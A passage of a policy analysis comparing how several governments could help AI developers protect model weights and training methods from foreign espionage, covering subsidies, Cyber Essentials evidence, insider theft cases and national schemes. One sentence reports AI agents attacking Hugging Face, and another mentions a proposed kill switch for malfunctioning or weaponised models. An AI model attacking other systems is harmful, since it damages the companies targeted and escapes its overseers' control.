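| Cyber Essentials (assumed fee of £400 plus VAT) | £480 | £180 |
| Penetration test | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Two login security keys for each person, at £50 a key | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Screening of 15 recruits, at £200 each | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Door controls and cameras | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Monitoring service | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| One security engineer, including tax and pension | £120,000 | £120,000 |
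| **Total** | **£205,480** | **£202,680** |

The subsidy saves Tarn £2,800, or about 1.4% of the bill. If Tarn bought only the review, the certificate, the keys and the screening, it would pay £7,680 instead of £10,480, and the subsidy would cover just over a quarter. The subsidy can therefore encourage a company to take its first steps, but it hardly affects whether the company can afford serious protection. Hardware limits on outgoing data or an isolated network would add far more to the bill, and no subsidy described above pays for either.

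A certified company with a turnover under £20 million also gets free cyber insurance with 24-hour incident support, according to Pyralink. For a small company this may be worth more than the voucher. The insurance would not help much with stolen model weights, since an insurer can pay for the investigation but can't get the copy back.

### Where the October Budget money goes

The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* reports that the Budget of 28 October 2026 allocated £154 million to cyber defence, including £60 million for Cyber Shield. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government also gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million over four years. Martin also lists £70 million for NCSC's centre for finding vulnerabilities and £40 million for a National Agentic Security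 Unit to deal with autonomous AI agents. Together with Cyber Shield, these come to £170 million, so the £154 million cannot cover all three.

Companies will receive very little of this as money. Cyber Shield will start with public and infrastructure networks, though some of its funding may go to the security firms that build and run its defensive agents. The vulnerability centre could help Tarn indirectly by finding flaws in software that Tarn uses. The AI Security Institute could also spend some of its money on the joint research into protecting weights. The 1,000 reviews, at £2,500 each, would cost £2.5 million over the life of the scheme, less than 2% of the £154 million.

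The largest sum meant for companies is still April's £90 million fund for smaller businesses. The Cabinet Office cited £90 million again, probably the same money, alongside its planned ban on ransom payments by public bodies and infrastructure operators.

The government may do more to change who pays by altering the law than by spending. According to techUK, it will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and on how to deal with insecure technology at source. If software suppliers had to pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products, Tarn might recover some of its losses from them. But Tarn also sells software, so its customers could make the same claim against it.

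### What the Cyber Essentials figures show

Cyber Essentials has more evidence behind it than any other British scheme for companies. In 2023 DSIT hired the research firm Pye Tait to measure its effects. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) compares survey responses from 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse with responses from 516 that had never had one. It also draws on interviews with 33 of the certificate holders.

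Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common threats. But those without the certificate were similarly confident in their understanding and security, which the researchers attributed to probable overconfidence. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well the scheme works.

The researchers looked for other effects instead of measuring attacks, because many organisations go years without noticing one and those that do may keep quiet about it. When they asked companies that use the scheme to manage their suppliers whether incidents had fallen, 8% said yes and 57% said it was too difficult to gauge.

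Their comparison also had weaknesses, which they acknowledge. The sample was not random, because the certification bodies passed the survey link to their own customers, and the researchers had no time to match each certified organisation with a similar uncertified one. For the uncertified group, they telephoned 8,845 organisations and got answers from 6%. The certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. If so, much of the effect attributed to the certificate in the survey would have happened without it.

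The technical evidence is better, though narrower. A 2015 study that DSIT cites found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies found that the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. These studies show that the controls work against the vulnerabilities they are meant to address, but not whether companies keep them in place all year.

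#### The insurance claims

Ministers rely most on insurance data to show that Cyber Essentials works. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that in October 2024 a minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme worked. The NCSC had earlier reported 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data.

Careful companies are more likely to get certified, so a lower claim rate among certified companies doesn't by itself show that the certificate works. Suppose 1,000 careful companies each have a 1% chance of a claim each year, 1,000 careless ones each have a 5% chance, and the certificate has no effect. If 900 of the careful companies and 100 of the careless ones get certified, the certified group would make 14 claims a year (9 plus 5) and the uncertified group 46 (1 plus 45). Certified companies would make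 about 70% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing.

But if careless companies are five times as likely to claim as careful ones, sorting alone can't produce a gap of more than 80%, even if every careful company gets certified and no careless one does. To explain a gap of 92%, careless companies would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim. That seems a lot, so the certificate probably does reduce claims, though by less than 92%.

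One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked its network of more than 2,800 independent firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and saw about 80% fewer incidents, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. Because the firms did not simply volunteer, the result can't be due entirely to careful firms choosing certification. But it only compares the network before and after, without a similar uncertified network as a control, and NCSC chose it to advertise the scheme.

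All of this concerns common attacks, and DSIT says the scheme does not address advanced, targeted ones. Insurance claims also leave out thefts that companies never noticed. The best argument for using Cyber Essentials against states is that, according to techUK, state-linked intruders in NCSC's own cases often got in through flaws the victim could already have patched. A certificate would make Tarn patch such flaws, but it would do little against a state prepared to use a flaw that nobody else knew about.

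### Reviews and automated defences

The UK government piloted the security reviews in 2023. It says that 98% of participants afterwards said they knew enough to identify threats to their business, and 98% committed to further action. Business West's *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme for UK Tech Startups Launched* reports that 89% thought the £500 was value for money. These answers came from people who had just received expert help at a sixth of its price. In the same government announcement, Jarvis says that 98% of businesses *lack* the knowledge to identify threats, which may be the pilot's result stated backwards.

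The six-month follow-up could provide better evidence. Before the scheme opened, 55% of companies did not screen new staff, according to NPSA. If the government published how many reviewed companies had started screening by the follow-up, readers could see whether the reviews change what companies do.

NCSC's automated services have a longer record. One of the earliest gets hosting companies to take down phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. NCSC reported that Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from more than 5% in mid-2016 to about 3% in late 2017. This was an achievement for British hosting companies, but it is weaker evidence that fewer people in Britain were deceived, because criminals may have moved their sites abroad, where they could still steal passwords from an employee in London. NCSC also had no comparison group to show what would have happened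 without its work.

The published figures for Early Warning are the numbers of alerts sent and organisations notified, which measure how busy the service is. NCSC could test whether the alerts work by delaying a random selection of non-urgent ones by a week and checking which companies had fixed the problem. Cyber Shield is too new to have results.

### The theft at ASML and NXP

The Netherlands has two of Europe's most valuable chip companies, the chipmaker NXP and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. On 10 July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of both, German Aksenov, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for illegally giving technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025).

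NL Times' *Court sentences Russian man to 3 years in prison* reported that Aksenov had copied files from his employers' servers. The court found that he shared them through Google Drive and Telegram, both widely used services, between January 2023 and August 2024, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). The judges acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks.

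Nobody stopped the ASML employee for about nineteen months. Before that, he had spent several years opening files that his job didn't require, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. Google also took nineteen months to detect Linwei Ding's uploads. Both companies are wealthy and have good security staff, but each case involved an insider whose access looked normal when each file was considered separately.

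The date of Aksenov's arrest is uncertain. Reuters reports that he was arrested in August 2023 and had been in custody since, which can't be right if he was still sharing files a year later. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* gives December 2024. August 2024 would fit the court's dates best.

It is also unclear whether the companies or the intelligence service noticed the copying first, so the case could support either spending on internal monitoring or asking the state for warnings. NXP said only that it had cooperated with prosecutors, and ASML declined to comment, which leaves other companies little to learn from the case.

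The AIVD, the Dutch domestic intelligence service, has described its part in an earlier case more openly. AIVD (2020) announced in December 2020 that it had exposed a Russian intelligence officer interested in AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology. AIVD staff confronted his sources to disrupt his work. The service also sent official reports to some of the companies and to a higher-education institution so that they could take their own steps. Two Russian officers had to leave the country.

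No company could have done most of that. But the AIVD also thought it very likely that the espionage had already harmed the organisations where the sources worked. Its warnings reached the companies in time to limit the damage but not to prevent it.

A conviction doesn't undo the damage either. In 2017 an engineer who had worked for Philips copied blueprints for medical scanners and passed them to a Chinese competitor, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026). When a Chicago jury convicted him in August 2026, the competitor was still selling X-ray tubes made with the stolen designs.

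### Why prevented espionage is hard to count

South Korean police reported detecting 9 leaks of technology to other countries in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The number may have tripled because foreign companies were stealing more, because the police were getting better at finding thefts, or because companies were more willing to report them.

A count of this kind can even rise because protection is improving. Suppose foreign spies commit 100 thefts a year and the authorities discover 10 of them. Better protection then halves the thefts to 50 and raises the discovery rate from 10% to 40%, so the authorities discover 20. The official figure has doubled even though thefts have halved, which could make a successful policy look like a failure.

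Surveys have the opposite fault, since they include thefts that companies only suspect. In a survey of more than 1,000 companies by the German digital trade association Bitkom, 96% reported data theft, espionage or sabotage in the past year, according to IO+. About two-thirds confirmed that an attack had succeeded. Companies attributed 37% of attacks to foreign intelligence services, up from 28% a year earlier, but few companies can tell who attacked them.

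Some successes could not be counted even if everyone reported honestly. If a spy reads about a company's defences and picks an easier target, nobody records the decision, and the theft may just happen elsewhere. If Tarn turns down an investor after a call from MI5, it never learns what the investor would have done. An agency that did stop a theft may have to keep quiet to protect its informant.

The British government will soon have better figures on ransomware, because it plans to make medium and large businesses report it. Ransomware is easier to count than espionage, since attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid. A duty to report wouldn't uncover thefts of model weights that companies haven't noticed.

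### The Lords and the government's answer

Without figures on thefts prevented, outsiders can still ask whether the defences have been tested. On 16 November 2026, after a nine-month inquiry, a House of Lords committee called the UK's planning for national emergencies "out of date, underfunded and untested", according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). The peers wrote that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks and hostile states.

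The Cabinet Office promised to review the committee's report carefully, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. It pointed to its Be Ready campaign, which asks households to keep emergency supplies, and to Albiston Shadow, a large home defence exercise planned for 2027. It also cited more than £1 billion for pandemic security, as London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'* reported. The exercise is a fair response to the criticism that plans are untested, although it hasn't happened yet. The other measures have little to do with cyber attacks, and ten days later the government's plan for those had been delayed again.

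51% of the MPs surveyed by the security firm NCC Group thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance*). NCC Group sells protection against those risks, and the survey recorded MPs' opinions rather than measuring resilience. Both the survey and the peers' report provide little evidence about espionage. The committee was worried about power cuts and empty shelves, and a government could prepare very well for those without stopping foreign intelligence services from copying secrets. Israel's Comptroller had better evidence for a similar complaint, because he could show which official guidelines ministries had no power to enforce.

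The peers' most useful proposal for a company is a legal duty for public and private organisations to run regular stress tests (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). Their examples were sectors such as food, energy, water and medicines, so the duty might not cover AI developers.

Tarn could run the equivalent test for espionage without waiting for a law. It could fill a file as large as its model weights with random data, hire testers to copy it out of the network, and time how long its security team took to notice. Even if that took nineteen months, Tarn would have learned of the delay from its own testers and not from a real theft.

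## Which arrangement suits an AI developer in each country?

A developer can estimate how much outside help it needs by timing its own team's response to a staged theft. Whether a government can provide that help depends on where the developer's staff, owners and model weights are. For several leading developers, these are in different countries.

The help has to fit the attacker, because a certificate designed to stop criminals does little against a foreign intelligence service. It has to come quickly, within hours if somebody is already copying weights. Staff and investors have to trust the arrangement enough not to go elsewhere. The company has to be eligible, and it has to be able to pay the bills and tolerate the delays. The state also has to be able to act to protect the weights, which may not be possible if they are on a server abroad. A developer should first check that it is eligible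 and that the state can protect its weights, since a scheme that fails on either will do nothing for it.

### Does a foreign state want this model?

A developer can judge its risk by asking what a foreign intelligence service would gain from a complete copy of its servers. Many start-ups adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A spy who copied such a company's servers would get some customer data and useful engineering, but the underlying model is already public. A state also has little reason to steal a model that is worse than the ones its own companies make.

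For a start-up like that, advice is probably enough if the founders follow it. In Britain they should take the subsidised security review, get Cyber Essentials certification and join Early Warning.

A developer needs more than advice if its model can do things that no freely available model can, or if its training methods would save a rival a year of work. Even a laboratory of twenty people might have such methods, so headcount is a poor guide to who needs more protection. These developers need to aim for the top two of RAND's security levels, and no government in this comparison has a scheme that would get them there.

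A company can go from the first group to the second in a single training run, while official protection takes much longer to arrange. The company should therefore talk to the agencies before the run starts.

### Four designs and who supports them

#### Voluntary advice

The British government relies mostly on advice to protect companies outside essential services. Asked in February 2026 about legislation on AI-related cyber threats, Baroness Lloyd cited existing rules such as data protection and a voluntary code for software vendors (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A minister defended the narrow scope of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by saying that the failure of essential services threatens lives, though he thought other businesses should still do a great deal to protect themselves (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information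 Systems) Bill Debate*).

The best argument for advice is that most attackers don't need sophisticated methods. In *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out that the AI-assisted campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They argue that a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure buys more protection today than a pound spent on training an advanced model. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

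They also wrote in August that AI was not yet finding new ways into a well-kept network. That claim now looks weaker. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Good basic security includes patching quickly, but a company can't patch a flaw until a fix exists.

The main drawback of relying on advice is that the most valuable developers get roughly the same help as everybody else. According to TechRadar, the Alan Turing Institute has suggested a partial remedy for universities. The government would draw up a classified map of AI research in higher education, and research-intensive universities would set up committees to help assess the risks of projects. With a similar map of companies, MI5 would know whom to call when it learns that a foreign service wants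 a particular technique. Officials would have to guard the map well, because that service could also use it to choose targets.

#### Treating developers as critical infrastructure

Several members of the House of Lords want the Bill to cover more. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a regulated digital service. In her note in the UK Parliament list, she calls it a probing amendment, which peers use to make the government explain itself, and asks whether the definition includes large language models and chatbots. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors for regulation, because he thinks the Bill's 12 sectors leave out too much of the economy. The government has rejected his proposal for a single regulator.

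A good argument for regulation is that the public would bear much of the harm if a dangerous model were stolen. A regulated developer would have to report thefts and could not quietly cut its security budget before a funding round. The government accepted similar reasoning for data centres, which it designated as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to regulate as essential services, according to the UK government's *Data centres*.

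But critical infrastructure rules are mostly about keeping services running, and a developer could meet them while spies copied its model weights. The peers' proposals for AI would do little to prevent such theft, because they mainly address what AI might do to other people. Lord Tarassenko's amendments, which he tabled after AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" for models that malfunction or that somebody turns into weapons, which the government resisted, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

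Critics also fear that regulation delays products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. The figures cannot show how a duty to protect weights would affect releases, because neither the UK nor the EU had one of the kind discussed here.

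#### Defence on request

Canada's Parliament chose this design in 2019, when it let CSE defend a designated private system if the owner asks in writing. For AI developers, the nearest proposals are American. RAND thought that reaching its top security level would probably require help from the national security community, and Sella Nevo has since called for a national effort to reach it.

This is the only one of the four designs that applies an agency's secret knowledge of attackers to a developer's own network while leaving the developer free to refuse. The developer can't buy that knowledge elsewhere. The design also works fast if the agency installs its sensors before an incident. In return, the developer has to accept a foreign-intelligence agency inside its network for years. The work also takes skilled analysts, who are scarce, so a government could not offer this to every AI company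 that asked. In 2025 CSE's only authorisation for non-governmental bodies seems to have covered three organisations.

#### Designation with vetting

The French government supports designation with vetting in practice through its restricted zones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the threat, since their two highest levels of protection for training methods include vetting to government standards.

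Their argument is hard to answer, because an employee can memorise a method and no filter on outgoing data will catch that. But vetting works best against people who already have suspicious connections. It might have missed Linwei Ding, whose offer from Beijing came after Google had hired him. Vetting also slows recruitment and puts off some foreign researchers, and a developer competing for a few hundred engineers worldwide may lose more that way than it would to a spy.

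#### A bargain over electricity

The British government's Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026 offers operators help connecting to the electricity grid if they meet five tests, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). One test is security, which includes sharing information with the NCSC and meeting cyber standards above the baseline. Only data centres that the government judges "strategic" qualify for the extra support, and it has not yet settled what the word means.

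A shorter wait for power could be a better incentive than any of the subsidies so far. The government thinks Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times that of all its present data centres, and the shortage of power is holding operators back. A developer planning a large cluster would ignore a £2,500 grant, but it might well accept hardware limits on outgoing data to get power several years sooner. However, the security test, as Legal 500 describes it, is about secure computing for the NHS and other public services. The government would have to add the protection of model weights to it, and could do that before it defines "strategic".

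### What exists in each country

In the table, *open* means that an ordinary AI developer can get the help, and *selective* means that the agency chooses whom to help. *Closed* means that a scheme exists but normally excludes AI developers. The entries are current to the end of November 2026, except that Canada's Bill C-8 was last reported before a Senate committee in May.

| Country | Advice | Warning | Assurance | Monitoring | Intervention | Direction |
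|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Open | Selective | Open | Open, from outside the network. Cyber Shield *proposed*, for government and infrastructure first | Selective, with consent | Closed. Bill *proposed* to widen it |
| Israel | Open | Open | Private certificates, some of which the Bill would recognise | Sharing between operations centres *proposed* | Selective, with consent. Compulsory version *proposed* | Closed. Bill *proposed* to widen it |
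| Canada | Open | Selective | Open | Closed unless the minister designates the system | Closed unless the minister designates the system | *Proposed* for vital services |
| Australia | Open | Selective | Open | Closed | Selective, with consent. Compulsory version closed | Closed |
| Japan | Open | Selective, and fuller for cleared staff | Open | Closed | On the attacker's server only | Closed |
| France | Open | Selective | Open | Closed | Selective | Restricted zones can cover a developer |
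| South Korea | Open | Selective | Open | Closed | Selective | Closed unless the state lists the technology |
| Germany | Open | Selective | Open | Closed | Closed, mostly for infrastructure | Closed |

Assurance is open to AI developers but of limited use to them. It mostly consists of general certificates for IT systems, such as ANSSI's approval of cloud hosts in France, and none of these schemes includes a test of how well a company protects model weights.

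France is the only one of the eight countries with a settled procedure for vetting the people who handle a private laboratory's own secrets. The table has no column for vetting because it isn't one of the six kinds of help.

### Britain: Google DeepMind and an independent rival

Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. It can have everything the table marks as open, but most of it would add little to what Google's own security teams already do. MI5 and NPSA could help more with threats from people, by privately warning DeepMind about a recruiter or an investor in a partner company. DeepMind has no right to such a warning, and it can't have its researchers vetted by the state for access to its own secrets. The most useful additions would be a named MI5 contact and voluntary state vetting for the few dozen people with the deepest access.

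Ineffable, the British developer that raised $1.1 billion in 2026, is the best British candidate for a scheme like Canada's if it trains and stores its models in Britain. It has no parent with a security team the size of Google's, and the state could physically reach everything that needs protecting. NCSC could already help an independent developer that consents, under its advice and assistance function, so the government could start with a pilot and would probably need money and analysts more than a new law.

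An independent developer also gets some protection from the rules on foreign investment. AI is one of the sensitive sectors in which a buyer needs government approval before certain acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act. Hewitt, Leiter and Gild (2026), in *UK Proposes Updates to Scope of National Security and Investment Act Regime*, describe a plan to expand and clarify those sectors, with detailed rules due later in 2026. The founders can't order an intelligence check on a buyer, but this procedure makes officials look at one. It can also delay a funding round, so a company short of cash should allow time for it. (Google bought DeepMind in 2014, seven years before the Act.)

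A developer dealing with the UK government should also check which department to contact. According to Mondaq, the science and technology department that introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill. The secure AI infrastructure programme also began under the old department.

### France: Mistral

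Mistral is a Paris company that trains its own language models. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, with a minority stake. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and sells access to others. It doesn't need to keep the published weights secret, but it has to stop anyone from tampering with them before release. It also has to guard its unreleased models, its training methods and the information that business customers give it.

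France's scheme fits those assets well. Mistral can ask a ministry to assess its work, and the economic value of a leading model could justify a restricted zone. The zone should probably cover the engineers who handle unreleased weights and the team that develops training methods, but not sales staff or people who work only on published models. That would limit hiring delays and give the state less say over the rest of the company.

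A zone would not stop a hacker with a stolen password, and ANSSI offers Mistral no equivalent of CSE's sensors. ANSSI would fill that gap if it monitored the edge of the zone on request. Mistral would find this easier to accept from ANSSI than from CSE or NCSC, because ANSSI defends networks and doesn't belong to an intelligence agency.

The zone also can't extend beyond France. In February 2026 Mistral announced an investment in data centres in Sweden. France can require approval for anyone who logs in to a zone's network remotely, including a technician in Sweden, but it can't make entering a Swedish building a French crime. Mistral would do best to keep its unreleased models in France and use foreign sites for models it has already published.

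### Israel: AI21 Labs and Safe Superintelligence

AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, sells language models to businesses and has published the weights of some of them. It can call the National Cyber Directorate's CERT and accept or refuse its help. That arrangement is reasonable for a company with business customers, and the Directorate's advice is worth following even though nobody enforces it. If the cyber defence bill passes, AI21 will need to find out whether it counts as an essential organisation or a digital service provider, the category with the fewest benefits. Israeli newspapers reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company. American ownership would make its position much like that of the London offices discussed below.

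Safe Superintelligence, an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, needs a different arrangement. Its founders planned in 2024 to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so the Bill would require little of the company beyond reasonable precautions. Its secrets are mostly methods that its researchers know from memory and take with them between the two offices.

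The Directorate can do little about that, but the Shin Bet can investigate a foreign service that approaches the Tel Aviv staff. A regular channel for Shin Bet warnings would help most, with voluntary vetting if the staff accept it. Israel already vets people for defence work, so it has the skills. However, a laboratory that got its vetting through a defence contract might also come under Malmab.

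### Canada: Cohere

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, has the clearest route to on-request defence of any developer here. In December 2024 the Canadian government said it would invest up to C$240 million in computing capacity for Cohere. Given that commitment, ministers would probably find that the company's systems are "of importance to the Government of Canada", the legal test for designation.

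The minister would first have to add Cohere to the existing order, which doesn't seem to cover AI developers. The plan was for CoreWeave, an American company, to run the new data centre, so Cohere and CoreWeave should agree in their contract who can invite CSE in and which servers its sensors may cover.

Even if Cohere were designated, it would lack vetting for its staff, and CSIS could not warn it frankly about them, because CSIS has to leave the names of other Canadians out of what it tells a company. Letting CSIS give those names to a head of security with a clearance would be a smaller change than creating zones like France's. But the rule protects employees from losing their jobs over unproved suspicions, so Parliament would have to give anyone named some way to reply.

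### South Korea: Upstage

Upstage is a South Korean start-up that has published the weights of some of its models. In August 2025 the government chose it as one of five teams for a national project to build AI models, with support that included computing power.

A South Korean AI developer can get advice from the National Intelligence Service on protecting trade secrets, and can report a suspected leak. The state has not clearly put AI models like Upstage's on the list of national core technologies, so the heavier penalties for taking a core technology abroad may not apply. If the state listed them, government support could become a burden, because a foreign sale might then need the minister's approval.

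Export control makes no sense for published weights, since anyone abroad can already download them. A better design would list specific unpublished training methods and give the developer that holds them help in return, such as checks on recruits and monitoring on request.

### Germany, Japan and Australia

Neither Germany nor Japan normally clears people to handle a company's own secrets. German officials already run sabotage checks at vital facilities and could extend them to a few laboratories, which would come close to the French scheme.

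A developer in Japan could benefit most from asking to join the operators who share data with the government, because police can't disable a hostile server until someone finds it. A developer in Australia should choose a data centre covered by the critical infrastructure law and agree with the operator in advance how it will respond to an order.

### When the parent and the weights are in the United States

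The hardest case is a developer's foreign office. OpenAI chose the UK in April 2026 for its first permanent home outside the US, and Anthropic planned to expand its British operations to accommodate 800 staff, Jarvis said. Suppose such an office has several hundred staff in London and its parent company keeps the weights in an American data centre.

| What a spy might want | Where it is | Who can defend it |
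|---|---|---|
| The weights | American data centre | The parent, with the FBI and other American agencies |
| The London staff | Britain | MI5 and the police, with NPSA's advice |
| Laptops and logins in London | Britain, though the parent keeps many of the records | The parent, with NCSC's help if the company asks |
| Training methods | Shared documents in America, and people's heads in both countries | Both governments, each for the people on its own soil |
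| A copy of a model on a British server | Britain | The data centre operator, under British rules |

British agencies can't defend the American data centre, but they can help defend against misuse of access to it from Britain. If a foreign service paid a London engineer to read documents about training methods using his normal login, he would commit the crime in London, even though the servers are in America. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

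MI5 might be the first to hear about a spy in the British subsidiary of a Californian AI developer, from a source in the foreign service he works for. It would then need evidence, and the parent company's security team in California holds the record of which documents he opened. MI5 could ask the company for it or go through the FBI. Their interests may differ, because the company wants to cut off his access within minutes, whereas MI5 may want to watch him long enough to identify the officer who runs him. The parent should decide beforehand who in London can talk to MI5 and who in America can act on what MI5 says. Those people need security clearances, or the warning may never reach them.

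#### Who controls the weights

The American government has shown that it can restrict who uses an American model. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, in any country, access to its two strongest models, according to the University of Surrey. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody until the controls ended on 1 July. A British engineer in London is a foreign person under American law, so a similar order could in principle lock a subsidiary's staff out of their own company's work.

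RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, treats Washington's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models as one sign of a wider effort to reclaim control of frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, similarly said in October that the state needed "meaningful control" over technologies the country depends on, according to ITPro. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that by September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. An American developer's British subsidiary could therefore face two governments with powers over the same model, neither of which has promised to protect it from spies.

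#### Regulating the local arm

Britain can regulate part of a foreign company without controlling the whole of it. The Bill's data centre rules would apply to a foreign operator that delivers its service in the UK, according to Mondaq. In July 2026 the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, mostly through their European arms, as critical third parties to the financial sector and put them under three financial regulators, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. It has since added five more companies. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

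A government could regulate AI just as narrowly, for example by setting security rules for the London office's access to the parent's systems and leaving the American data centre to American law. But the financial regime exists to prevent outages, so officials would need to write new rules for theft. A developer might also have to answer to both governments for the same login system. Microsoft has asked for changes to the Bill so that it doesn't face two sets of duties for the same data centres.

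#### What the British agencies would learn

A subsidiary can limit what it gives away fairly easily if it deals with each agency separately.

- *NPSA* needs to know about the office and how the company screens staff. It doesn't need to know how the model works.
- *NCSC* needs a list of the London network's addresses for Early Warning, and technical traces if there is an intruder.
- *The AI Security Institute* learns a great deal about what the model can do when it tests it, but can do so without holding the weights.
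- *MI5* may learn personal details about employees, which the company should share only under a clear legal basis.

Some of this information could go beyond NCSC. GCHQ can lawfully use what NCSC learns for its other functions, and British agencies routinely share intelligence with American ones. This may concern a subsidiary with an American parent less, since the American government can already question the parent. A customer in Paris or Seoul might mind more. American export rules could also limit what the London office may tell British officials about the model, so the parent's lawyers should work out what is allowed before an emergency.

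A modest arrangement therefore suits such an office best. The office needs warnings, advice on staff and a cleared contact in London. Its staff should have only a restricted interface to the weights, so that their laptops cannot reach the weights directly. Designation or an agency's sensors in the office would reduce trust without covering the data centre.

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments, not companies, to negotiate guarantees of access to American models. The same negotiations could settle which agency a company should call first after a theft and what information each side may see.

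They also recommend running frontier models on British machines, so that a foreign government can't switch them off. That would change the subsidiary's position, because British agencies would have weights in Britain to defend. The US government would have to approve the export, and the British data centre would need to be as secure as the American one from the first day, because a spy could steal the weights from either.
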